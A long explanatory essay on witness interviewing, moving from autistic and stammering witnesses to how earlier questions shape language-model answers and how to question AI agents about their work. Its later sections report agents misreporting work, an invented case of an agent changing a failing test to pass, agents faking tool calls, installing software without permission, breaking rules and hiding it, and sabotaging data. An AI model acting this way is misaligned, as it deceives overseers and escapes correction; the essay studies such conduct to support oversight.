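Autistic adults often recall less than other adults in free recall but do about as well when questions give them more structure. Maras, Dando and colleagues (2020), in *The Witness-Aimed First Account (WAFA)*, suggest several reasons. An autistic witness may remember individual details well but find it harder to use the links between them as cues. They may also divide an event into parts differently from other people, or find it hard to organise an account around what the listener needs to know.

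Maras and colleagues reject starting with specific questions instead, because interviewers would have to choose the questions from what they already knew or thought important. Autistic people don't seem to be more prone to memory distortion than others, but some studies suggest that they are more likely to guess or comply when an interviewer presses them.

The WAFA lets the witness structure her own account. The interviewer asks her to name, in a few words, the most important thing that happened, then writes her answer on a sticky note and puts it on the wall. He asks for something else, and keeps asking until she has nothing to add. The shop customer's notes might read "man shouting", "money from till" and "ran out at side". The interviewer then goes back to each note in turn, asks her for everything she remembers about that part, and uses her own words in his follow-up questions.

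To test this, Maras and colleagues showed 33 autistic and 30 non-autistic adults two short films, one of a handbag theft and the other of a bar fight. Each person saw one film intact and the other cut into segments of a few seconds and shuffled. About half an hour after each film, half the participants had a WAFA interview and the others a standard interview that began with a free account of the whole film. The figures cover the whole interview.

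| Group and film | WAFA: correct | WAFA: wrong | WAFA: accuracy | Standard: correct | Standard: wrong | Standard: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic, intact | 125.4 | 13.1 | 91% | 114.0 | 17.6 | 86% |
| Non-autistic, intact | 145.0 | 15.5 | 91% | 129.0 | 17.8 | 88% |
| Autistic, shuffled | 100.7 | 15.3 | 87% | 82.9 | 18.7 | 81% |
| Non-autistic, shuffled | 117.0 | 19.1 | 86% | 99.0 | 20.0 | 83% |

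Overall, the WAFA produced about 16 more correct details per interview, an increase that was only just statistically significant, and raised accuracy from 84% to 89%. Autistic and non-autistic adults benefited by a similar amount, so the method didn't close the gap between them. But with the intact film, autistic adults in WAFA interviews gave nearly as many correct details as non-autistic adults in standard ones. Because both groups benefited, an officer could use the notes with any adult who struggles to tell a story, without knowing whether she is autistic.

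Shuffling the film made recall less complete and less accurate in both groups, which suggests that everyone relies partly on an event's structure. A real witness who sees only parts of a crime may have similar trouble. The notes may have helped by dividing up the event, but they also gave people an extra chance to think through the film before describing it. *Forensic interviews conducted with autistic adults in Japan*, a review, adds that the researchers counted details but didn't examine whether the accounts were coherent.

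### People who stammer

A person may remember an event clearly and still give a short account because speaking is difficult. In Maras and colleagues' experiment with a film of a fight, 26 of the 67 adults had a stammer. Those who stammered gave an average of 38.3 correct details in free recall, compared with 46.7 for the others, with no difference in accuracy. When later prompted about things they had mentioned, they gave slightly more correct details than the others (30.4 against 28.9). The difference over the whole interview was not statistically significant.

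The researchers had thought that either free recall or specific questions might be harder for people who stammer. In free recall, they have to search their memory without help while monitoring their speech. Specific questions make it harder to avoid a difficult word. The results fit the first prediction better, but the experiment didn't measure mental effort, so this explanation is an inference. The people who stammered were also 11 years older on average, and more of them were men, which might account for some of the difference.

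Many of those who stammered said afterwards that their memory was fine but that they had swapped words or said less to avoid stammering. They may therefore have withheld details they were sure of, not just those that fell below their report criterion. An officer should be slow to assume that a long pause means the account is over or that a vague word means the witness is unsure. Participants suggested letting people give evidence in writing or meet the interviewer beforehand, but the experiment didn't test either idea.

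### Cues from the witness

The sticky-note results suggest that an interviewer can make free recall easier without telling the witness anything about the event. Dando and colleagues tested two simpler methods. They showed 149 adults a 56-second film of a shop robbery and interviewed them two days later. Before the free account, one group drew anything that reminded them of what had happened. Another group thought back to the film and said the first word that came to mind, then did the same again a few times. The interviewer guided the third group through mentally reinstating the context, as in the Cognitive Interview.

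| Preparation | Free recall: correct | Later questions: correct | Whole interview: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own sketch | 15.8 | 9.7 | 91% |
| Own words | 12.2 | 10.2 | 89% |
| Interviewer's guidance | 11.0 | 9.3 | 84% |

Nearly all the benefit came in free recall, where the witness would otherwise have had to find cues without help. The later questions produced about the same number of correct details in each group. People who made their own cues also made fewer mistakes in the free account, though everyone made few. Sketching was clearly better than saying words, perhaps because a drawing helps the witness remember where people and objects were, or because the witness can look at it while talking.

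The experiment had no group that gave only a free account, so it can't show how much either method adds to an ordinary open request. The participants were aged 20 to 41, so the results may not apply to the boy in the shop. A person who stammers might dislike saying single words on demand, and some adults feel embarrassed about drawing. But the instruction "Draw anything that reminds you of what happened" contains no information about the robbery, so if the customer draws a knife, the idea didn't come from the instruction.

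### When the officer can't wait

*Verbal, Visual, and Intermediary Support for Child Witnesses with Autism* notes that the first officers to arrive typically question witnesses straight away, before a full interview. If a robber left two minutes ago, these officers need a description to search for him and have no time for sketches or practice stories.

When a witness says little, the interviewer can still ask questions that name a topic without suggesting an answer, such as "What did he look like?" or "Which way did he go?" "Was he wearing a dark jacket?" is worse because it suggests an answer. If other people may be in danger, the interviewer should ask directly whether the witness saw a weapon.

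No experiment described here tested how two or three urgent questions affect a later free account. The experiments on retrieval-induced forgetting suggest that questions about the man's jacket might make the customer slightly less likely to mention his gloves later. That seems a small loss if the description helps the police catch him. The officer should ask only what he needs for the search and leave the rest for the interview.

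The next interviewer can read the record of the earlier questions and then say, "I know you've already answered some questions. I wasn't there, so please tell me everything from the beginning, including anything you told my colleague."

### Asking early and returning to open recall

An early specific question is also reasonable when a witness has had help giving an open account but still says very little about something important. The officer should first give her time, repeat her own words and let her make notes or a sketch. He may have to ask a very young child sooner. Brown and colleagues cite a study in which the NICHD protocol worked best with three- and four-year-olds when interviewers relied heavily on "who", "what" and "where" questions about things the child had mentioned.

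After a specific question, the interviewer should return to the most open prompt possible, as Brown and colleagues trained their interviewers to do. If the officer asks the boy "Where was the man?" and he says "By the money", the next prompt is "Tell me what happened by the money." This uses a cue the boy supplied himself and keeps him from getting used to a run of short questions.

Returning to open prompts can't undo the effect of a suggestive question. If the officer asks "Did he have a knife?" and the boy says yes, asking him to describe it may produce a convincing story about a knife he never saw. In the pirate experiment, 14 of the 128 children not only agreed that they had visited the fire station but also described the trip. The officer should therefore record his question with the boy's answer, and look for other evidence of a knife before relying on that answer.

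## How earlier questions change a language model's answers

Once the officer has asked the boy about a knife, he can't go back and interview him as if he hadn't. With a language model, a questioner can start a second copy from the same text, leave out the question about the knife, and see whether the answer changes. This makes the effect of earlier questions easier to measure in models than in people. But most of the experiments use yes/no questions, quizzes or set tasks, not accounts of an event.

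### What the next answer depends on

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability based on the whole context. The program running the model picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the context. If someone questions an agent about a finished job, with the log in its context, its answer to question number *k* is a draw from:

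P(answer *k* | log, earlier questions and answers, question *k*)

The vertical bar means "given". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it:

P(answer | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × ...

The first words of an answer therefore influence the rest of it, in the same way that earlier answers influence later ones.

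Suppose an agent has tidied a folder by renaming some files and moving others. Someone asks, "Why did you delete the backup?", although the log shows no deletion, and then asks for a full account of the job. The agent's context now contains the log, a question that presupposes a deletion, and the agent's reply. The agent could therefore be more likely to include a false claim about the backup in its account. But the question hasn't changed the log or the model's weights (the numbers set by training), so a fresh copy that receives only the log and the request for an account is unaffected.

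Psychologists have struggled to find out whether a misled witness still has her memory of the hammer, but anyone can open the agent's log and check that the original record is still there.

Because answers vary at random, one copy from each group could easily differ by chance, so a fair comparison needs many copies. If 3 out of 100 fresh copies mention a deletion and 15 out of 100 copies that were asked the leading question do (invented figures), the question probably caused the increase.

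*Reading Between The Lines* (2026) used copies this way to study wording in simulated legal questioning. Five copies of the same session each received a different form of question. Answers to open questions averaged 89 words longer than answers to closed questions and 108 words longer than answers to high-pressure questions. Each copy received only one form, so the order of questions can't explain these differences.

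### Agents that save their conversations

An earlier question can still influence a fresh copy of the model if a record of the question remains. Some agents save parts of their conversations to a lasting memory and look them up later, so a leading question could affect an interview held days afterwards.

*Lyfe Agents* (Kaiya, Naim and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which earlier questions could change later answers. Its agents are characters in a virtual town, and the researchers interviewed them before and after events such as a murder investigation. At the start of an interview, an agent writes a summary from the 15 memories most relevant to the first question. It then updates the summary and its memory between questions. The first question therefore influences which memories the agent starts from, and the agent can later draw on the interview itself.

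Under the same design, an agent deletes old memories that closely resemble new ones. Suppose an agent has stored the fact that a suspect left a hotel with a bloody knife, and an interviewer asks what the suspect did with the gun. If the agent then saves a similar memory with a gun in it, it might delete the one with the knife. This would resemble the older theory that misinformation overwrites a witness's memory, but Kaiya and colleagues did not test for it. When they repeated interviews about which school club each agent wanted to join, they reset the agent every time.

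False information in a stored memory can change a model's answers. In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026), it changed 82 of 1,064 answers to multiple-choice questions, with large differences between models. To keep a first interview from influencing a second, a questioner would have to clear the conversation and restore the memory to its state before the first interview.

### Human mechanisms and their counterparts

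A model can make the same mistake as a witness, but for a different reason. The table compares four of the human mechanisms with what might happen in a model.

| Human mechanism | Possible counterpart in a model | Evidence for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion: a false detail from a question enters a later account | The detail stays in the context and makes matching answers more likely | Shown for agreement with false claims; plausible for later open accounts |
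| Forced answers: a guess later seems like a memory | The guess stays in the context and shifts later answers | Shown for yes/no answers supplied by an experimenter; plausible for longer inventions |
| Withholding: a witness leaves out details she doubts | The model declines to answer | Partly shown, but models may also decline because of how the question is set out |
| Retrieval-induced forgetting: recalling some details makes related ones harder to recall | Answers about some details make related ones less likely to appear | Absent so far, although other kinds of interference occur |

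Practice with "orange" can make "banana" harder for a person to recall, but a model still has both words in its context. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made some human-like errors, including falsely recognizing words that fitted a list but weren't on it. However, they recalled the list itself nearly perfectly.

Similar items in a context can still interfere with each other. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models had to report the latest value of something that had changed many times, but they often gave an earlier one. Telling them to forget the earlier values improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and the errors then clustered around the values just before that instruction. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) distinguishes this interference within a context from the forgetting that further training can cause. The 2025 result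 suggests that telling an agent to ignore an earlier question may work less well than removing it from the context.

### How one answer shifts the next

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested whether a model's answer to one question changes its answer to another, using 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Armstrong instructed each model to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, asked a question such as "Is chess a sport?", inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer, and then asked a different question about chess. Six questions on each of 120 subjects gave 3,600 ordered pairs. The two versions of each conversation differed only in the inserted answer, which was a single token.

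Armstrong measured the change in log-odds, which for a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

Coupling = log-odds of a second "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of a second "Yes" after a first "No"

If the probability of a second "Yes" is 60% after a first "Yes" and 45% after a first "No" (invented figures), the coupling is the difference in log-odds, 0.41 − (−0.20) = 0.61.

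In 21 of the 22 models, changing the first answer moved the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the very small Qwen3-0.6B, it moved by 71 points. The direction of the effect also varied widely. A first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for every pair of questions in Qwen3-0.6B, but for only 12% of pairs in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. That figure rose to 81% when the instructions described the model as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. A first "Yes" that makes a second less likely isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who calls chess a sport might reasonably deny that it is mainly a hobby.

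Armstrong also compared the models' internal activity after "Yes" and after "No" and found a pattern that was similar across topics. Removing this one pattern left at most 17% of the effect in any model. In the models trained to follow instructions, removing a random pattern left at least 75% of it. This is good evidence that the earlier answer causes the shift through a common mechanism within each model. It is less clear how far the result extends to ordinary conversation, because the experimenter wrote the first answers and every question was yes/no.

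The order of two questions can change people's answers. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) cites a 1997 Gallup poll about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. When asked about Clinton first, 50% of respondents said he was honest, and when asked about him second, 57% did. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. But the proportion of people who gave opposite answers about the two men was almost the same in either order (22.1% and 22.5%).

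Kang tried to test whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 shows the same regularity, but the model's answers hardly varied. It gave one answer with near certainty for 17 of 18 question pairs when asked directly, and for 7 of 8 when it played a survey respondent. Some results also depended on which labels stood for "yes" and "no". A model's probabilities may therefore be a poor substitute for the spread of opinion in a population.

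The same problem affects Armstrong's coupling scores. If the log-odds fall from 7 to 5, the probability of "Yes" only falls from 99.9% to 99.3%, and the model will almost always give the same answer. When the instruction-trained models were asked the second question alone, they gave their answer with a probability of at least 99% in about two thirds of the pairs tested. The average shifts in probability likely combine many answers that barely moved with a smaller number that changed completely.

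*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) varied the order of questions about affordable housing near the respondent's home and farther away. The order changed the estimated effect of distance in all four models tested, by 0.10 to 0.37 on the study's scale. In people, the change was 0.04, which was not statistically significant. The study didn't compare models and people directly, so it doesn't establish that the models were more sensitive to order than people.

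### Early commitments in longer conversations

A model may also answer before it has all the information and then rely too much on that answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) with 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They took tasks that a user would normally give in one message, split them into pieces, and revealed at most one piece per message.

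In one problem, a boy needs 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that hasn't yet been given the melting rate might answer three hours. The correct answer is five, because he gains only 12 an hour.

The models performed 39% worse on average across six types of task when the information came in pieces. When they received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the new wording explains little of the loss. The researchers also tried repeating the information with two of the models. The table gives the average score out of 100 on four of the tasks.

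| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One message, original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| One message, list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, with everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece at a time, with each message repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The most useful comparison is between the second and fourth rows. In both, the last message contains the complete task, but in the fourth row it follows an earlier conversation. Performance in the fourth row was 18 points lower for GPT-4o-mini and 14 points lower for GPT-4o, even though the models had already had several chances to answer correctly. The earlier conversation seems to have kept hurting performance even after the models received the complete task.

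Premature answers may be part of the reason. On the coding and mathematics tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. But Laban and colleagues sorted the conversations afterwards and did not control when a model answered. Some problems may be both harder to solve and more likely to get an early answer. A better test would assign models at random to answer early or wait.

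These models are now old, but newer ones can have similar trouble. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT 5.1, GPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 in conversations where the user's requirements changed, and found relative drops in accuracy of up to about 30%. This test is harder because the model has to replace old information as well as add to it. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which studied models that look up documents, found that at least one kept nearly all its performance when a question was spread over a conversation.

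Removing a model's old replies from the conversation may help. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that these replies can carry errors and invented facts into later ones. Replacing them with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often worked as well as keeping everything. However, about 36% of the users' messages made sense on their own, so removing replies may be less safe when each question depends on the last.

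### False assumptions and stated beliefs

Researchers studying suggestion in models have mostly looked at the immediate answer. In an example from *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), the question assumed that a politician from the German party AfD had held a language course at a rival party's conference, and asked whether the AfD had taken it badly. A Llama model said yes. Like Loftus's question about the broken headlight, this example shows how a question's wording can affect the answer to that question. To test for contamination, an experimenter would have to ask the model for an open account afterwards and count how often it mentioned the language course.

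There is more evidence about sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. *Check My Work?* (2025) tested models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families on questions from a simulated student. Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student suggested a wrong answer and rose by up to 14.7 when the student suggested the right one. It changed more for the smaller models in each family than for the full-sized ones. As with the screeching brakes, a correct answer that follows a hint is weaker evidence that the model knew it already.

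The user's wording also matters, but its effect differs between studies. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites research by Dubois and colleagues in which sycophancy rose from questions to statements to expressions of conviction. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which used questions about images, found a different pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In single-message tests, the model's sycophancy rate was 60% when the user stated a wrong answer, 36% when the user presented it as a belief, and 14% when the user expressed conviction.

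The same study compared single messages with longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall rate was 40% to 44% with a single message and 51% to 52% over several, depending on the measure. GPT-5.4-Mini's stayed at about 44%. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), all three models tested were more sycophantic when the user gave their opinion over several rounds. These results are better evidence of the influence of earlier messages than the studies of wording are, but a longer conversation can also put more pressure on the model. Neither study changed only the order of a fixed set of questions.

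Even a neutral follow-up can change an answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which asking "are you sure?" reversed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) suggests that models change their answers because a user who agreed would be unlikely to ask again. This is similar to deference in a witness.

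The rates in these studies depend heavily on the material, so no single figure measures a model's general suggestibility. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, models gave in to the user 16.6% of the time on questions about epidemiology and risk factors, but only 1.8% to 5.5% in the other four categories.

### Forced answers and permission to decline

Like witnesses, some models guess less when they are allowed to decline. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small set of tests on older GPT models. In one test, a model answered all 100 questions although the evidence it needed was missing. An instruction to decline in such cases stopped unsupported answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-3.5-turbo still gave them 6% of the time.

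But a model that declines to answer may not be uncertain in the way a cautious witness is. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" to the answer options, then removed it for the questions on which models had chosen it. The researchers also replaced "Unknown" with unrelated words such as "Triangular" to test whether models were responding to the word's meaning or just to the extra option. They argue that the format itself causes some refusals, including on questions the model can answer. An interviewer who lets a model decline might therefore lose some correct answers as well as wrong ones.

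Both studies changed the instructions or options for the question itself, so they are about wording. Armstrong's experiment is closer to forced fabrication, because each model had to continue from an answer it hadn't chosen. But a model could repeat an invention only because the text is still in its context, whereas Zaragoza's participants mistook their inventions for memories.

### Answering freely before filling in a form

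The nearest equivalent of free recall before cued recall may be letting a model write in its own way before it fills in a fixed format, such as a form with labelled fields. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Tam and colleagues that strict formats reduced performance on reasoning tasks by 10% to 30%. One explanation is that a form can make the model write its answer before it has worked through the problem. By the formula above, whatever it writes next depends on that answer.

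*The Format Tax* (2026) found that requiring a format reduced performance in every open-weight model tested. Most of the loss came from asking for the format, and little came from the software that forces the output to fit it. Models recovered most of the loss when they wrote freely first and reformatted the answer in a second step, or when they reasoned at length before answering.

The benefit depends on the model and the task. Recent closed models, whose weights are not public, were resistant to the effect in the same study. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise found that formats did little harm to strong models on hard tasks, or to any model on tasks it already got right more than 90% of the time. Formats mainly harmed weaker models that had to follow them while still reasoning. In three comparisons, unrestricted reasoning scored 87, 56 and 60, while reasoning first and submitting a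 structured answer in a second round scored 86, 51 and 59.

These findings favour putting the free answer first for weaker models. But the free stage helps a model because it can solve the problem before committing to an answer, whereas a witness's free account is useful partly because the interviewer hasn't told her anything yet. An agent reporting on a finished job may gain less from writing freely first, because the log already records what it did and there is less to solve.

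## Questioning an AI agent about what it did

An agent can report from its log only if it can still read the log. The whole log may be in its context after a short job, but during a long one, the software that runs the agent may have replaced the early steps with a summary. An agent that takes over the work in a new session may have only a few notes. If a detail is missing from the context and from every file the agent can open, the agent may still give a plausible answer, because it can generate whatever usually comes next in such a report.

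An agent's statement "I ran the tests and they passed" reads the same whether it is based on the test output, a summary or a guess, so a questioner needs to know what the agent's context contained when it answered. Even with the full record in context, an agent may still report falsely. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) gave agents a true log of their actions before they reported, and the rate of one type of false report fell only from 80% to 71%.

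### Why a fluent report may be a reconstruction

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, which write and edit software. A typical session had 59 actions, but the agent's report typically made only four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log.

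The researchers also tested whether reports drift towards what the agent had planned to do. They sorted the steps in each plan, log and report into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated:

Drift = share of the report's steps that match the plan − share that match the log

Steps count as matches only if they occur in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it and reads it again, but never runs the tests. If it then reports that it read the file, edited it and ran the tests, all three reported steps match the plan but only two match the log. The drift is 3/3 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

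Reports didn't generally match the plan better than they matched the log. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. This could happen if the agent was partly reconstructing the job from its intentions. Some of the correlation comes from how drift is calculated, though. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log, so drift can rise above zero only when the agent departs from the plan. The measure is also coarse, because the reports had only four claims and six types of action.

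One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another said it had created a pull request (a proposal to change a shared program), but its log contained no command that would create one. Both agents described how such a job normally ends.

### How often agents misreport their work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code for a billing service. Each set fit in the model's context, and the prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

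By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The table shows how they described these incomplete reviews, with four of the models as examples.

| Model | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
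| GPT-5.6-sol | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| All 12 models | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the faults that the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. But the researchers designed the tasks to need long, thorough reviews, partly because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates may be lower in easier work.

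Smyth and colleagues also cite a 2025 investigation by the research group Transluce, in which a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have taken actions it had not. OpenAI attributed the false claims to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. The training may have helped, since the rate without it is unknown.

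Developers now test for the problem themselves. According to the same paper, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the models' behaviour and risks, lists overclaiming success as one of the problems found. Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion.

Misreporting is also common in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%). Many of these claims appeared in reports of work the agent had actually done. In one session, an agent added four files to a list of six and reported that the total had risen to 14.

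Yang and colleagues studied types of false claim by collecting 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Of the 339 they could classify, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. For the other 56, the records didn't show the true state of the work, so an agent's admission isn't proof that it made a mistake, especially since models tend to agree with users. The collection can't show how often agents admit mistakes when challenged, because it includes only cases in which they did.

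### A procedure for questioning an agent

Suppose a developer wants to find out what an agent did on a finished job. Before asking anything, she saves the log and the state of the files somewhere the agent can't change them, because agents can tamper with records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

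The saved files can show effects that nobody noticed at the time. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent in a university laboratory that installed 107 software components without permission. A routine review the next day found a separate package the agent had installed, but the laboratory didn't discover the 107 components until days later.

The developer then starts a copy of the agent from the saved state and says, "Describe everything you did on this job, in order. Include anything that failed, anything you left undone and any departure from your instructions." She doesn't name the departure she suspects, so the agent can't simply repeat it back to her. She might also ask it to be honest, since prompts that encourage honesty were among the best techniques when Anthropic compared ways to make models more honest.

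Next, she asks the agent to expand on its own statements, much as an officer follows up a witness's free account. If it says it fixed a calculation, she says, "You said you fixed the calculation. Tell me exactly what you changed."

After that, she asks neutral, specific questions from a list she wrote before reading the account:

- Which files are different now from when you started?
- Which files did you not open?
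- Which tests did you run after your last change, and what were the results?

The question about tests is meant to elicit the evidence behind a claim of success. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated version of the program the plugin had to work with. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

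She asks leading questions and questions about suspected misconduct, such as "Did you switch off the security check?", in separate copies of the agent started from the same saved state, so that they can't affect the main interview. Earlier text can change even how models describe themselves. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) describes a study in which a preliminary exercise often led models to say they had subjective experiences, which they almost always denied in the comparison conditions.

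Models probably differ in how easily a questioner can sway them. According to a summary titled *Eleos AI Research*, the outside organisation Eleos interviewed Claude Mythos Preview about its welfare and found it significantly less suggestible than Claude Opus 4. That finding may not apply to questions about its work. The developer can test this by asking some copies about an act that, according to the log, never happened. If 8 out of 20 admit to it (invented figures), she shouldn't put much weight on an admission to the act she suspects.

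She also shouldn't give agreement between copies the same weight as agreement between witnesses. Five customers each saw the robbery, but five copies share the same model and log, so if a summary in the saved state contains a mistake, all five may repeat it.

Finally, she checks every claim against the log, then searches the log for important actions that the agent didn't mention. Another model can do much of this, but how well it does depends on its instructions. Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which kinds of false claim to look for and how to compare each one with the records. It found 87% of the false claims in a set of real reports, and about 9% of its flags were wrong. When they only asked the same model to find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 21% of its flags were wrong.

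A checking model can also accept claims it should reject. The model Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. The developer should check some of the results by hand.

If she has a complete log and wants only the facts, she may not need to question the agent. Questioning is more useful when the log is too long to read in full, or when she wants to know how far she can trust the agent's usual reports.

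### An invented case: the changed test

An online shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but its program charges £4 for delivery on an order of exactly £50. One of the program's 12 tests fails as a result. A developer tells an agent to repair the program without changing the tests. The log contains eight details that a scorer can count:

1. The agent ran the tests.
2. One test failed.
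3. The agent edited the program.
4. It ran the tests again, and three failed.
5. It undid the edit.
6. It changed the failing test to expect a charge of £4 instead of nothing.
7. It ran the tests once more.
8. All 12 tests passed.

The program still charges £4 for delivery on a £50 order. The agent has broken its instructions and hidden the fault from anyone who relies on the tests.

The developer has one open request and two questions. Her neutral question is "Which files are different now from when you started?" Her leading question is "Why did you turn off the rounding check?" According to the log, the agent never touched that check.

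Suppose she begins with the open request. The agent replies, "I ran the tests and one failed. I corrected the delivery calculation and ran the tests again. All 12 now pass." The reply contains four correct details and one false claim, because the calculation is still wrong. When she asks which files are different, the agent says it changed the failing test to expect £4. When she asks about the rounding check, the agent says it turned the check off because the check was interfering with the calculation.

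Suppose she asks another copy the two questions first and gets the same answers. She then asks for an open account, and it says, "I ran the tests and one failed. I edited the program and turned off the rounding check, then undid the edit. I changed the failing test to expect £4 and ran the tests again. All 12 now pass." Seven details in this account are correct and one is false.

She follows the recommended procedure with a third copy, which gives the same open account as the first. She asks what it changed when it corrected the calculation, and it says it edited the free-delivery rule and then undid the edit. She asks which files are different and learns about the test. She puts the leading question to a separate copy and scores that answer separately.

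| Report (invented) | Correct | Wrong | Completeness | Accuracy | Reports the changed test | Falsely admits turning off the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open account given first | 4 | 1 | 50% | 80% | No | No |
| Open account given after the questions | 7 | 1 | 87.5% | 87.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Whole interview, open account first | 5 | 2 | 62.5% | 71% | Yes | Yes |
| Whole interview, questions first | 7 | 1 | 87.5% | 87.5% | Yes | Yes |
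| Recommended procedure | 7 | 1 | 87.5% | 87.5% | Yes | No |

The scores depend on answers that could easily have been different, so they aren't evidence for either order. They do show why completeness and accuracy aren't enough. The account given after the questions scores better on both than the account given first, but it mixes a true admission with a false one. A manager who read only that account would think the agent had volunteered both.

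The first account is 80% accurate but omits the most important fact, the changed test. The omission is useful to the developer because it shows that, if the agent normally writes reports like this one, she would not have learned about the change from its report. She couldn't have found this out if she had started by asking which files were different.

### Misconduct that an open account leaves out

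The advice to begin with free recall comes from research on cooperative witnesses. The customer in the corner shop has no reason to hide the robbery, so if she leaves something out, she has probably forgotten it or isn't sure of it. But an agent may leave out its own misconduct even when the evidence is in its context.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. In some runs, the rule appeared in an internal document and the software repeatedly prompted the agent to finish the job. Agents broke the rule in 43.6% of these runs, and in 98.3% of those cases the rule had appeared on their screen before they started using the work tools. Their final reports often didn't disclose the violation.

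Agents make similar omissions when something goes wrong by accident. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) simulated ordinary errors, such as missing files and web pages that wouldn't load. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, agents responded with unsafe behaviour, such as searching private files or getting around access controls. They told the user about only half of this behaviour.

Direct questions can get an agent to disclose what it has omitted. In a test by Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged an experiment by replacing some of its data with zeros, then let the run appear successful. It disclosed the change only when the questioner directly asked it to vouch for the work. Several other models made unauthorised changes but reported them, so not every agent needs to be asked.

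The developer should therefore ask specific questions about changed tests, skipped steps, permissions and deleted data, even when the agent's open account sounds complete and honest. She also has to check the log, because an agent that leaves out misconduct may deny it when asked.

### Testing the order on agents

None of these studies compared open accounts that agents gave before specific questions with ones they gave afterwards, and such an experiment may not exist yet. Applying the rule to agents is therefore an inference from evidence that early questions can affect witnesses and that earlier text can affect a model's answers.

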